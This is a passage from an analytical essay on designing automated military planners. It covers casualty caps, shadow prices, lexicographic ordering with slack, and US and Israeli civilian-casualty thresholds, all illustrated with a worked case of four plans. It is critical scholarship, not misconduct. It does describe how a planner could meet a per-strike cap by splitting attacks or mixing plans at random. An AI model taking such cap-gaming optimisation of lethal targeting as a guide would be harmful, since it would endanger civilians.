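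For larger problems, Tu and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how many units in each state should receive each action. With five machines in one version of the problem, a network trained on several problem sizes scored 13.28, compared with 13.77 for the exact optimum, 12.47 for a standard rule called the Whittle index and 8.95 for random choices. A network trained on ten machines also beat the Whittle index on 100. No exact optimum was available at that size, so the fairness lost by approximating is unknown.

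The 2026 paper extends the theorem to a wider class of fairness measures, including suitably scaled alpha-fairness, and adds a central decision-maker whose choices affect all the units. In its main application, a taxi operator sets prices and directs fleets of 60 to 300 taxis in a simulation based on New York trip records. Tu and colleagues think the exact linear programme requires too much computation even after the reduction to counts, so they use a learned policy. That policy specifies only how many taxis do each thing, so a separate step has to assign individual drivers at random. Without random assignment, a military planner that correctly sent one company in three to the front could send the same one every time.

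## Setting casualty caps for each group

A casualty cap is an upper limit on the deaths or risk that a plan may impose on a named group. With a cap of 5 expected civilian deaths, the planner must reject Plan 4 no matter how many soldiers it would save. Caps can also make the planner choose a plan that no civilian weight would, such as Plan 3. If designers allow at most 15 expected deaths in each company and 5 in the village, Plan 3 is the only one left.

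### How a planner works under caps

An MDP with caps is a constrained MDP. It has one objective, as usual, plus a separate count of expected deaths for each capped group. The planner looks for the policy with the best objective among those that keep every count within its cap. With caps, the linear programme described earlier becomes

minimise Σ xₜ(s, a) D(s, a)

subject to Σ xₜ(s, a) Dₖ(s, a) ≤ cₖ for every capped group k

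where xₜ(s, a) is again the probability that the operation is in state s at step t and the planner takes action a, D is the total number of deaths expected from taking action a in state s, Dₖ is the number in group k, and cₖ is that group's cap. Each cap adds only one line, so caps cost little to compute. The best policy often involves chance, although it never needs more random choices than there are caps.

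In the worked case, chance lets Plan 4 back in. Suppose the planner carries out Plan 4 with probability q and Plan 1 otherwise. Expected civilian deaths are then

16q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 15q

which reaches the cap of 5 when q = 4/15. Total expected deaths are 22 − 2q, or about 21.5, compared with 22 for Plan 1 alone. No other policy that meets the cap has a lower total.

The draw meets the cap on average, but about 27 percent of the time it selects a plan with 16 expected civilian deaths, more than three times the cap. Using the draw saves only half a death on average. Designers can exclude such plans by requiring every plan in the draw to meet the cap on its own, which leaves only Plan 1. This restriction makes the search much harder for a planner that works step by step, because the problem is no longer a linear programme.

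### The exchange rate inside a cap

The shadow price of a cap is how much the objective would improve if designers loosened the cap by one unit. Raising the village's cap from 5 to 6 lets the planner use Plan 4 instead of Plan 1 in another 1/15 of cases, which reduces total expected deaths by 2/15, or about 0.13. Plan 4 kills 15 more villagers and 17 fewer soldiers than Plan 1, so each extra villager death that the cap allows prevents 17/15 soldier deaths. This ratio is the break-even civilian weight from earlier. A designer who sets a cap therefore accepts a rate for trading villagers' lives against soldiers' lives, probably without realizing it.

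The trade-off rate between villager and soldier deaths is the same for every cap between 1 and 16, so a cap of 5 is hard to justify by counting lives. A designer who values a villager at more than 17/15 of a soldier should lower the cap to 1, and one who values a villager at less should raise it to 16. A designer needs some other reason to choose a cap in between, such as a promise to the village or a belief that each further death in the same place is worse than the last.

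Shadow prices can also change abruptly when caps interact. Under the mixture of Plans 1 and 4, company A's expected deaths are 15.2. If designers add a cap of 15 for that company, the planner has to use Plan 3 some of the time. Its best policy is then Plan 1 with probability 11/18, Plan 3 with probability 1/6 and Plan 4 with probability 2/9. Total expected deaths rise only from about 21.5 to 22.1, but the shadow price of the village's cap rises from 0.13 to 3.67. The price stays at 3.67 only until the village's cap has been raised by a sixth of a death, to about 5.17. At that point the planner can satisfy company A's cap without Plan 3, and the price drops back to 0.13.

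If the planner has to choose a single plan, the shadow price is even less informative. With only the village's cap in force, the planner chooses the same plan at every cap from 5 to 15, then switches to Plan 4 at 16. A commander would learn more from a list of the caps at which the chosen plan changes, with the deaths in each group before and after each change.

### Capping the average or the chance

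A cap on expected deaths doesn't limit how often the actual number exceeds the cap. Designers who care about that can instead cap the chance of a high death toll, for example by allowing at most a 10 percent chance that more than 5 villagers die. Whether a plan meets that limit depends on how the villagers' risks are linked.

| Plan | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of more than 5, independent risks | Chance of more than 5, villagers live or die together |
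|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 94% | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 38% | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 99.9% | 16% |

If the villagers' risks are independent, only Plan 1 passes the chance cap. Plan 3 fails, although it meets the cap on expected deaths exactly. If the villagers live or die together, Plans 1, 2 and 3 all pass. The chance cap allows a 5 percent chance of losing the entire village but not a 38 percent chance of losing six people or a few more, because it doesn't measure how far deaths exceed the limit. A cap on the average number of deaths in the worst tenth of outcomes avoids this fault. For Plan 3, that average is about 9 if the risks are independent and 50 if they are fully linked.

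According to the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, the US military's procedure for estimating collateral damage aims at less than a 10 percent probability of serious or lethal wounds to non-combatants. A programmer would have to ask whose risk this refers to. If it means each villager's risk of death, Plans 1 and 3 pass. If it means the chance that anyone dies, even Plan 1 fails when the risks are independent, because a hundred risks of 1 percent give a 63 percent chance of at least one death.

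McNeal's figures also show that a cap may limit little of the harm. Fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the procedure caused collateral damage. Someone had knowingly accepted that damage for the sake of the military advantage in only 8 percent of those cases. In 70 percent, the target had not been identified correctly, and in 22 percent, a weapon malfunctioned. A cap could limit the harm from these two kinds of error only if the planner's forecast included them.

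### When no plan meets every cap

Suppose designers cap deaths at 10 for each company and 5 for the village. Plan 1 exceeds company A's cap by 10 deaths and Plan 3 exceeds it by 4. Plan 2 exceeds the village's cap by 5 and Plan 4 exceeds it by 11. Mixing plans can't meet both caps either, because any mixture that holds company A to 10 expected deaths results in at least 8.7 in the village.

Designers could replace the caps with penalties, adding k deaths to a plan's total for each death above a cap. If k is less than 5/7, the planner returns Plan 4, which has the largest breach. If k is higher, it returns Plan 3. But a penalty is a weight, so it brings back the trade-off that the caps were meant to prevent. Alternatively, designers could treat the village's cap as binding and allow plans to exceed company A's. A planner that then minimised total deaths would return Plan 1, with deaths in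 company A at twice its cap.

The safer default is to return no plan and report the conflict. Standard optimisation software can find a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Here that set contains the caps on company A and the village, so the staff would know that raising company B's cap wouldn't help. They could look for new plans, postpone the operation, or ask someone to raise a cap. An army may raise a limit that it adopted as policy, but no commander can authorise an attack that breaks the proportionality rule.

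### The American cut-off value

The American military used a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which Adams (2017) defines as the highest number of possible civilian casualties per strike within a decision maker's authority. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, a commander who expected a strike to kill more people than this had to ask a superior, and the request could go as high as the defence secretary or the president.

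A plan above the cut-off value can still go ahead with permission, so the cut-off is not a constraint in the planner's sense. In the worked case, a commander with a cut-off of 5 could approve Plan 1 or Plan 3 but would need a superior's permission for the other two. A planner could imitate this by returning the best plan for each level of authority. The commander would see Plan 1, while a superior with a cut-off of 16 or more would also see Plan 4 and have to decide whether saving 17 soldiers justified 15 more deaths in the village.

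Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) originated with a strike called off on 7 October 2001. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander could answer such objections with "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in". In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30. Gersten recalls that the limit for a strike on Osama bin Laden was later 30, while the limit for a low-level commander was usually zero.

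Military Times (2016) explains that a value of zero meant forces could hit the target only if there was no chance of killing civilians. The limits rose in 2016, and Forces News' *US Civilian Casualties* describes a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location and allowed up to 10 civilian casualties in several areas. Gersten remembers waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a value of 15. He says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to use his own judgment. This is one officer's memory, but it suggests that higher approval was not hard to get.

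The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed. He saw strong evidence that civilians fared better when the value was lower, and thought that commanders far from the people they bombed needed such a check. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a value of zero gave Islamic State time to commit more atrocities. Neugroschel (2019) similarly warns in *The Danger of a Perfect Strike* that restrictive targeting rules have unintended consequences. Woods compares the harm from strikes, while Deptula also counts the harm that a strike might have prevented, which a planner would have to forecast separately.

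A cap also depends on the accuracy of the forecast that the planner compares with it. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that the US military never checks its forecasts against actual deaths, because it stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. When he worked on targeting for the 2003 war, the forecasts relied on old Iraqi census figures. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike hadn't known the civilians were there. The forecast didn't include them, so no cap would have stopped the strike.

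Automated search makes this problem worse. Suppose the cap is 5 deaths, each candidate plan would really kill 7 villagers on average, and the forecasts are normally distributed around 7 with a standard deviation of 2. About 16 percent of the plans will have a forecast of 5 or less and pass the cap. A staff that compares three such plans has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that passes by mistake. An automated planner that searches thousands will find hundreds and may well choose one. Designers can reduce the danger by setting the cap below their actual limit or by checking the chosen plan with a separate forecast.

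### The Israeli limits in Gaza

In December 2024, The New York Times published an investigation of Israel's rules for air strikes after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Dawn, citing a Reuters summary, reported that the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes on a wide range of targets when up to 20 civilians were at risk. In earlier wars with Hamas, according to The Jerusalem Post, officers could risk up to five civilian deaths and, rarely, ten. The change let the military bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting, as before, until they were alone outside.

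Commanders sometimes went well beyond 20. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that they occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians. Common Dreams describes an order of 8 October that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and the military later removed this daily limit.

The forecasts behind these limits were crude. Israel Hayom notes that the military had used detailed surveillance in earlier campaigns but now estimated the number of civilians present from statistical models of mobile phone use. Such a model can be right on average for a neighbourhood but badly wrong about one building, which matters because the limits applied to single strikes. The Forward mentions a strike on a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander that came without warning and killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

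The rules became stricter in November 2023, when the military halved the limit for low-level targets, according to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but maintained that it had always fought within the law. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel faced a threat to its existence.

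No numerical threshold in force in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public for either the United States or Israel. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and in 2025 ended a programme for reducing civilian harm. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that a partial restoration of the programme was possible by August 2026. Ynet's *Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage* describes Israel moving approval for strikes in Gaza higher up the chain of command. None of these reports gives a figure, but armies classify their rules of engagement, so both may still use numerical thresholds.

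### Whether to fix the number in advance

The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) argues that commanders can sometimes decide before an attack how much civilian harm would be excessive. His argument is about autonomous weapons but applies equally to AI planners. A proportionality judgment requires estimating the civilian harm, estimating the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Software can do the first, which he considers mostly physics. People have to do the other two, but different people can do them at different times.

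For a strike on a specific target, Zając proposes that a commander set the highest acceptable civilian harm some hours ahead. For common military equipment, he proposes a single limit, or "price tag", for a whole class, such as any enemy tank in one sector of the front over the next few days. Each limit needs an expiry date. A railway line will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building may stop being the centre of the enemy's defence within an hour. The price tag covers only the advantage that destroying a tank nearly always brings. The machine can't recognise when a particular tank is especially important, so it has to count any extra importance as zero, which makes it more cautious than a human crew.

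Zając answers several critics. Marcus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar station at a given moment will be worth. Zając agrees that nobody can do this before the war, but thinks it can be done an hour before the attack. Otherwise, he argues, armies couldn't use torpedoes or artillery either, since these also take time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck wrote that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that people can still agree on the extremes, for example that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and killing one usually isn't. Daniele Amoroso objected that price tags ignore differences between civilians, such as children's greater claim to protection. Zając rejects such distinctions because he thinks ranking civilians is more likely to make some of them seem acceptable targets.

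The answer to Doswald-Beck leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. A planner needs one number, but reasonable people may disagree about everything between 1 and 100, and all the caps that change the planner's choice in the worked case lie within that range. Zając himself says it would be a sign of insanity to claim that a life is worth seven families' homes but not eight. The best way to use his argument is probably to set the cap near the bottom of the disputed range. This would also satisfy the legal philosopher Adil Haque, whom Zając quotes as holding that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A cap that low would exclude some justified attacks, and a commander would have to argue for those individually.

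Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that using a cut-off value is not in itself a war crime, because a war crime under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires a particular state of mind. But commanders must not treat the value as conclusive, or even presume from it that a strike is lawful. A planner's cap should therefore be able to reject plans but not approve them. A plan that passes still needs a separate judgment about proportionality. With a cap of five, for example, a strike expected to kill three people can still be unlawful if the target is trivial.

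The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey doubts that commanders still make this separate judgment in practice. The law requires them to assess each attack in its context. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that a fixed benchmark turns this assessment into a calculation that the commander merely approves. She points to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first number one sees, and to the loss of skill from following recommendations without thinking them through. Software that quickly estimates casualties for many targets would strengthen both effects. Dorsey cites an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that with a limit of 20, "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

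Gersten's account fits this worry. He says that commanders went back to ordinary proportionality judgments when a strike exceeded the cut-off value. If so, they judged case by case only above the line, whereas Graham would require them to do so below it as well. Dorsey's argument is strongest against showing a commander that a plan is "within limits". It is weaker against the cap itself, because judgment without a number has its own biases. As Zając notes, commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of the moves they prefer and to value their own troops above foreign civilians. A designer could keep the cap but avoid anchoring commanders by having them record how much harm the target would justify before they see the cap or the forecast.

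### From limit to allowance

Critics often complain that a cap comes to work as an allowance. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, reports the concern that cut-off values obscured the legal duty to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and could even function as a licence to kill. Whether this is true of a planner depends on its objective. Suppose the planner minimises only its own side's losses, as it would under several published scores, with a cap of 5 expected civilian deaths. Civilian deaths within the cap then don't affect its score, so it will accept them for any reduction in its own side's losses. If the expected deaths are 21 soldiers and one villager under Plan 1, and 20 soldiers and five villagers under Plan 3, the planner returns Plan 3, accepting four more villager deaths to save one soldier.

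If the objective counts a villager's death the same as a soldier's, the planner chooses Plan 1, which causes only one of the five permitted deaths. It would make the same choice if a villager's death counted just over a quarter as much as a soldier's. Designers can therefore stop a cap from becoming an allowance by also counting civilian deaths in the objective, although a mixture of plans may still use the full cap.

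It is harder to test whether people treat a cap as an allowance. The American cut-off value began partly as a permission, since on Gersten's account it was meant to let commanders fire over a lawyer's objection. For Gaza, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites Airwars' count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. One would expect such a rise if officers treated the limit of 20 as an allowance, but the military had also attacked more kinds of target and given fewer warnings, so the count can't isolate the effect of the limit. That would require the forecasts for individual strikes, which should cluster just below 20 if officers were using up an allowance.

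### Limits per strike and the total

A limit on each strike doesn't limit total deaths in a campaign. At 20 civilians per strike, a daily limit of 500 would allow 25 strikes that used the full allowance. Without a daily limit, the total depends only on how many targets the military can find. The 136 strikes that Airwars counted killed at least 2,040 people, and a strike that killed 15 or 20 could have been within the per-strike limit. Lattimer recalls someone describing the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, where thousands of civilians died, as "death by a thousand proportional strikes". AI adds to the problem by removing a practical restraint. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) warn in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, that AI systems can generate targets faster than people can validate them.

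NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo shows how many deaths even a strict limit per strike could allow. *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* (van den Boogaard, 2019) cites a committee of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that counted 10,484 strike sorties and about 500 civilian deaths, a lower toll than the one Luban gives. That is one death for every 21 sorties, so a limit of one civilian death per sortie would have allowed more than 20 times as many. The committee inferred from the campaign's totals that NATO hadn't aimed to cause substantial civilian casualties, but it also asked about every incident in which three or more civilians seemed to have died. Van den Boogaard holds that commanders have to assess proportionality at every level, from the single attack to the campaign. Lattimer applies the whole proportionality test to each attack, so the test doesn't limit the campaign's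 total deaths.

A planner could get around a per-strike cap without anyone intending it. Plan 4, with 16 expected civilian deaths, exceeds a cap of 5 as a single attack but would meet it if split into four attacks with 4 expected deaths each. Similarly, if ten strikes over a month each expose all 100 villagers to a 5 percent risk of death, every strike meets the cap, but about 40 villagers would be expected to die.

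To prevent this, designers have to apply the cap to the village over the whole operation, and the planner has to keep a running total when it replans. The designers also have to decide what the planner subtracts from the cap after each strike. Suppose the cap is 5, and the first strike was forecast to kill 4 people but killed nobody. If the planner subtracts actual deaths, it can expose the villagers to the same danger again. If it subtracts forecast deaths, a strike that was forecast to kill 4 people but killed 9 would still leave room for one more death. Subtracting whichever number is larger avoids both results. But the planner would then need a reliable count of the dead after every strike, and according to Garlasco, the US military has not been making one.

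## Putting objectives in strict order

A cap on civilian deaths stops mattering once a plan meets it. Under a rule such as "civilians first", the planner must instead lower civilian deaths as far as it can, and may consider soldiers only when it can do no more for civilians. Designers can write this rule as a lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The planner finds the best achievable value of the top objective, discards every plan that falls short of it, and compares the remaining plans on the next objective.

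Suppose designers rank civilian deaths first and the highest group risk second. Plan 1 has one expected civilian death, fewer than any other plan, so the planner discards the other three and never applies the second objective.

Many moral views put objectives in strict order. Kasher and Yadlin rank groups of people by priority, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put not harming humans above everything else. A ranking also seems to spare designers from saying how many soldiers a villager is worth.

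### Why a very large weight is different

For a fixed list of plans, a large enough weight on civilian deaths gives the same result as a strict order, but the weight needed depends on the list. If the second objective is total deaths, any civilian weight above 17/15 selects Plan 1 from the original four. Suppose the planner then finds a Plan 6 with 0.9 expected civilian deaths and 41 expected soldier deaths, compared with 1 and 21 under Plan 1. A strict order selects Plan 6, while a weighted sum selects it only if a villager counts for more than 200 soldiers. Another plan might require a weight of two million, and nobody knows in advance which plans the search will find.

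If the quantities can take any value in a range, no single score can reproduce the ranking. Suppose one could. For each level of civilian deaths, the scores of plans with different numbers of soldier deaths would span an interval. Intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, because a plan with fewer civilian deaths must always score better. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contained. This is impossible, because a continuous range has more levels than there are fractions.

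The right order may also depend on the situation. Kasher and Yadlin rank soldiers above foreign villagers until the army controls the village, and below them after that. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) proves that when the order changes like this, there may be no fixed weights that reproduce the best policy. In the paper's four-state example, two states get the right actions only if the first objective's weight is exactly 1/3, and the other two only if it is exactly 2/3.

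To find the lexicographic optimum, designers could try many weights and pick the best policy afterwards. *LPPG-RL* (2025) points out that this requires a dense and accurate sample of the possible trade-offs, which becomes computationally demanding as objectives are added.

### Ties that almost never happen

Plan 6 also shows the main defect of strict order. It would kill 20 more soldiers than Plan 1 to reduce expected villager deaths by a tenth of a person, and casualty forecasts are far less accurate than that. Among thousands of plans with forecasts to several decimal places, two will rarely tie exactly, so the lower objectives almost never affect the choice. Leximin has the same weakness, as does a planner that ranks mission success first. Such a planner will choose a 90.1 percent chance of success over a 90 percent chance, whatever the casualties.

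The usual remedy is slack, the amount by which a higher-ranked objective may fall short of its best value to improve a lower-ranked one. The table shows the effect of slack when the planner ranks civilian deaths first and the highest group risk second, and must choose one of the original four plans.

| Slack in civilian deaths | Planner returns | Deaths in C | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Plan 1 | 1 | 20% |
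| 4 to 8 | Plan 3 | 5 | 14% |
| 9 or more | Plan 2 | 10 | 10% |

The amount of slack can matter as much as the order of the objectives. If designers reverse the order and allow no slack, the planner returns Plan 2, with nine more expected civilian deaths than under "civilians first". If they allow a slack of 4 percentage points on the highest risk, the reversed order returns Plan 3, just as the original order does with a slack of 4 deaths.

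Slack lets the planner choose Plan 3, which it would not choose under any civilian weight. But within the margin, slack gives the lower objective strict priority over the higher one. With a slack of 4, the planner would prefer a plan with 5 civilian deaths to Plan 1, which has 1, in order to lower the highest risk, company A's, from 20 percent to 19.9 percent.

### Slack when planning step by step

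Wray and colleagues built slack into value iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP. The planner starts with a rough guess of each state's value and keeps applying the MDP's value equation until the values barely change. Their version does this for one objective at a time:

1. It runs value iteration on the top objective.
2. In each state, it keeps only the actions whose value is within a small amount η of the best action's value.
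3. It runs value iteration on the next objective, using only the actions it has kept, and continues down the list.

In symbols, if Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a in state s for objective i, and Aᵢ(s) is the set of actions still available, then

Aᵢ₊₁(s) = { a in Aᵢ(s) : max Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ }

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in Aᵢ(s). The planner might give up η at every step, so with a discount γ the total loss could reach

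η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

To keep this within a total slack of δ, Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ.

This guarantee requires a tight limit on each decision. With γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 4 deaths, the limit η is 0.04. Suppose the choice between Plans 1 and 3 comes down to which road to take at the start. Taking Plan 3's road adds 4 expected civilian deaths in one decision, a hundred times the limit. The planner therefore rejects it and returns Plan 1, although the total slack would allow Plan 3. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that slacks with this guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. Designers can loosen the limit, as Wray and colleagues suggest, but then the total loss may exceed the slack.

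Discounting is also awkward for deaths. With γ = 0.99, a death 100 steps from now counts only 37 percent as much as a death now. Without a discount, η is zero, so the order is strict again. For an operation with a fixed number of steps, designers could instead divide the slack by that number.

The method always converges when the order of objectives is the same in every state. Once the higher objectives have settled, each update shrinks the difference between any two guesses by at least the factor γ, so they approach a single answer. If the order varies between groups of states, the proof must also assume that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. This is plausible if an army that gains control of the village never loses it, because the planner can solve the later states first. If control can pass back and forth, each group's values depend on the other's, and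 the guarantee may fail.

Wray and colleagues tested the method on road maps of ten cities for a car that can drive itself on main roads. When the driver was alert, the planner put travel time first, with ten seconds of slack to favour roads where the car could drive itself. When the driver was tired, it put avoiding manual driving first. Computing time is a poor reason to prefer a weighted sum, because on the Boston map the method took about 11,500 seconds, compared with 10,600 for a weighted sum, and a graphics processor cut the method's time to 393 seconds.

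Ordinary value iteration doesn't fit objectives that don't add up over time, such as limiting the risk of the most dangerous single step in an operation. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*, show that the planner then has to record the worst step so far as part of the state. But after a step at 5 percent risk, another step at 5 percent or less doesn't worsen this objective, so the planner may send a company in circles and never get it to the goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps.

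### A cap that moves with the best plan

*Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) proposed treating the problem as a series of constrained MDPs. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein) describes the procedure. The planner first minimises the top objective by itself. It then caps that objective at the minimum plus the slack and minimises the next objective. In the worked case, it finds a minimum of 1 civilian death, sets a cap of 5, and minimises the highest risk. Because the cap applies to the total, the planner can use all its slack on a single choice of road.

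According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda and colleagues also showed that the earlier method, which sets a limit at each step, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Slack causes this problem. Li and Sun (2017) prove in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* that a similar method without slack is exact when the number of steps is fixed.

As with fixed caps, the best policy may choose between plans at random. With a slack of 2, a planner restricted to single plans returns Plan 1. If it can toss a coin between Plans 1 and 3, the expected number of civilian deaths is 3, and company A's risk before the toss falls from 20 to 17 percent. Miura and colleagues note that designers may still want a policy without randomness because it is easier to interpret, but that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

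A cap set by adding slack to the best achievable result always leaves at least one plan. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over fixed caps, but in war it can also permit very harmful plans. If the least harmful plan would kill 40 villagers, a slack of 4 permits plans that kill up to 44, whereas a fixed cap of 5 makes the planner report that it has no acceptable plan. Designers who use slack therefore still need a fixed cap.

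Slack also makes the choice depend on plans the planner doesn't choose. With a slack of 5, the planner returns Plan 3. Suppose the enemy then destroys a bridge that only Plan 1 needs. The lowest achievable civilian toll rises from 1 to 5, so the limit rises from 6 to 10. The planner then switches from Plan 3 to Plan 2, which doubles expected civilian deaths.

Absolute thresholds avoid this. Tercan and Prabhu compare telling a driver to arrive within 30 minutes, which is an absolute threshold, with telling them to arrive "at most 20% slower" than the fastest possible time. All values that meet an absolute threshold count as equal. With a threshold of 6 civilian deaths, the planner returns Plan 3 whether or not Plan 1 is available. If no plan meets the threshold, the planner returns the one that comes closest.

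Thresholds are harder to use in programs that learn by trial and error. The standard method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, estimates how good each action is for each objective and looks for actions that meet the thresholds in order. Tercan and Prabhu found that it often fails when the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower ones concern the route. One reason is that the method keeps no running total of the rewards received. Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly, so that each change improves the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold while protecting the ones above it.

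### Preferences that need two numbers

Shakerinava and colleagues ask which preferences require a ranking. They start from the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which together imply that a person's choices maximise the expected value of a single number. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if one gamble is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is as good as the second.

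Strict priority violates continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that anyone who satisfies the other three axioms can still be described as maximising expected utility, if utility is a list of numbers compared in order. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The list then needs only two numbers, the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected utility if it is avoided.

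The result also extends to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events don't affect preferences about the future. Under a further condition on discounting, at least one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. In a constrained MDP, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the operation starts. The coin toss between Plans 1 and 3 shows that slack can make randomising necessary again.

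Safety First fits casualties badly if the unacceptable outcome is "a villager dies", because it doesn't distinguish one death from a hundred. If the villagers' risks are independent under Plan 1, it has a 37 percent chance of killing none of them. If the villagers live or die together under Plan 2, it has a 90 percent chance of killing none, so the planner prefers Plan 2 despite ten times the expected civilian deaths. Nothing that happens after the unsafe outcome affects the planner's preferences, so after the first death it has no reason to protect the other 99 villagers. Designers can avoid both results by using Hausner's more general form and making expected civilian deaths the first number. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict orders suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

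### Whether anything deserves strict priority

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that strict priority fails when outcomes are uncertain. A planner might have a rule that killing a villager is worse than any military loss. If the rule forbids every action with some chance of killing a villager, it forbids nearly all military action. If it applies only when a death is certain, it almost never applies. If it applies above some probability, say 5 percent, it permits each of two independent strikes with a 4 percent chance but forbids the pair, because their combined chance is 7.8 percent.

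A planner that minimises expected civilian deaths before anything else will always cancel the operation if cancelling would leave the villagers safe. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein built a planner that instead puts its assigned task first and avoiding harmful side effects second, with some slack on the task, meaning that it can accept a limited loss in task performance to reduce those side effects. An army that copied this order would avoid harming villagers only as far as the slack on the mission allowed.

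Defenders of strict priority have answers to Huemer. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate absolute moral rules. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, takes a different approach, building on Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk*. Smith considers the view that no number of mild headaches outweighs an innocent person's life. Giving a death infinite disvalue would express this, but it would make a drug with a 20 percent chance of killing the patient no worse than one with a chance of one in 100 million, since both would have infinitely bad expected value. Ranking options by a list of utilities, compared in order, avoids this problem. To avoid forbidding every slight risk, Smith lets decision-makers ignore some risks based on how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable.

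An army would find it hard to apply this exemption. If a planner ignored every individual risk of 1 percent or less, it would treat Plan 1 as harmless to the village, although one villager is expected to die. Smith's test avoids that mistake, since a civilian death in an assault near a village is hardly abnormal. But the planner forecasts probabilities, so someone would have to judge separately which deaths count as abnormal.

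These defences make strict priority coherent, but they don't establish that villagers should have it over soldiers, and Smith expressly doesn't argue that anything has strict priority. The headache example is persuasive because a life and a headache are such different things. Villagers' and soldiers' lives are much more alike, and hardly anyone would choose Plan 6, which sacrifices 20 more soldiers to save a tenth of a villager. Even "lives before time" fails as a strict rule, because the company at the river would keep putting off its crossing as long as another night's wait lowered the risk at all.

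Strict priority is more plausible for the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, because a planner needs no forecast to check whether a plan lists the village as a target. But Huemer's problem arises again when the target is a person who is only probably a fighter.

Designers therefore need slack when dividing danger between soldiers and villagers, and using it means giving up the claim that a villager's life outweighs any number of soldiers' lives. Raising the slack from 3 to 4 replaces Plan 1 with Plan 3, which means four more expected deaths in the village, five more in company B and six fewer in company A. Designers must choose both a ranking and a slack before the algorithm can run, and each choice is a moral decision about who should bear the risk of death.

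## Sharing dangerous tasks by lottery or rotation

Designers can use weights, caps and rankings to choose between plans. When two units could each do the dangerous job, they can instead keep the same plan and vary which unit does the job. The coin toss between companies A and B described earlier does this with Plan 1. It lowers the highest risk from 20 percent to 10.5 percent, almost as low as under Plan 2, with 22 expected deaths rather than the 30 under Plan 2.

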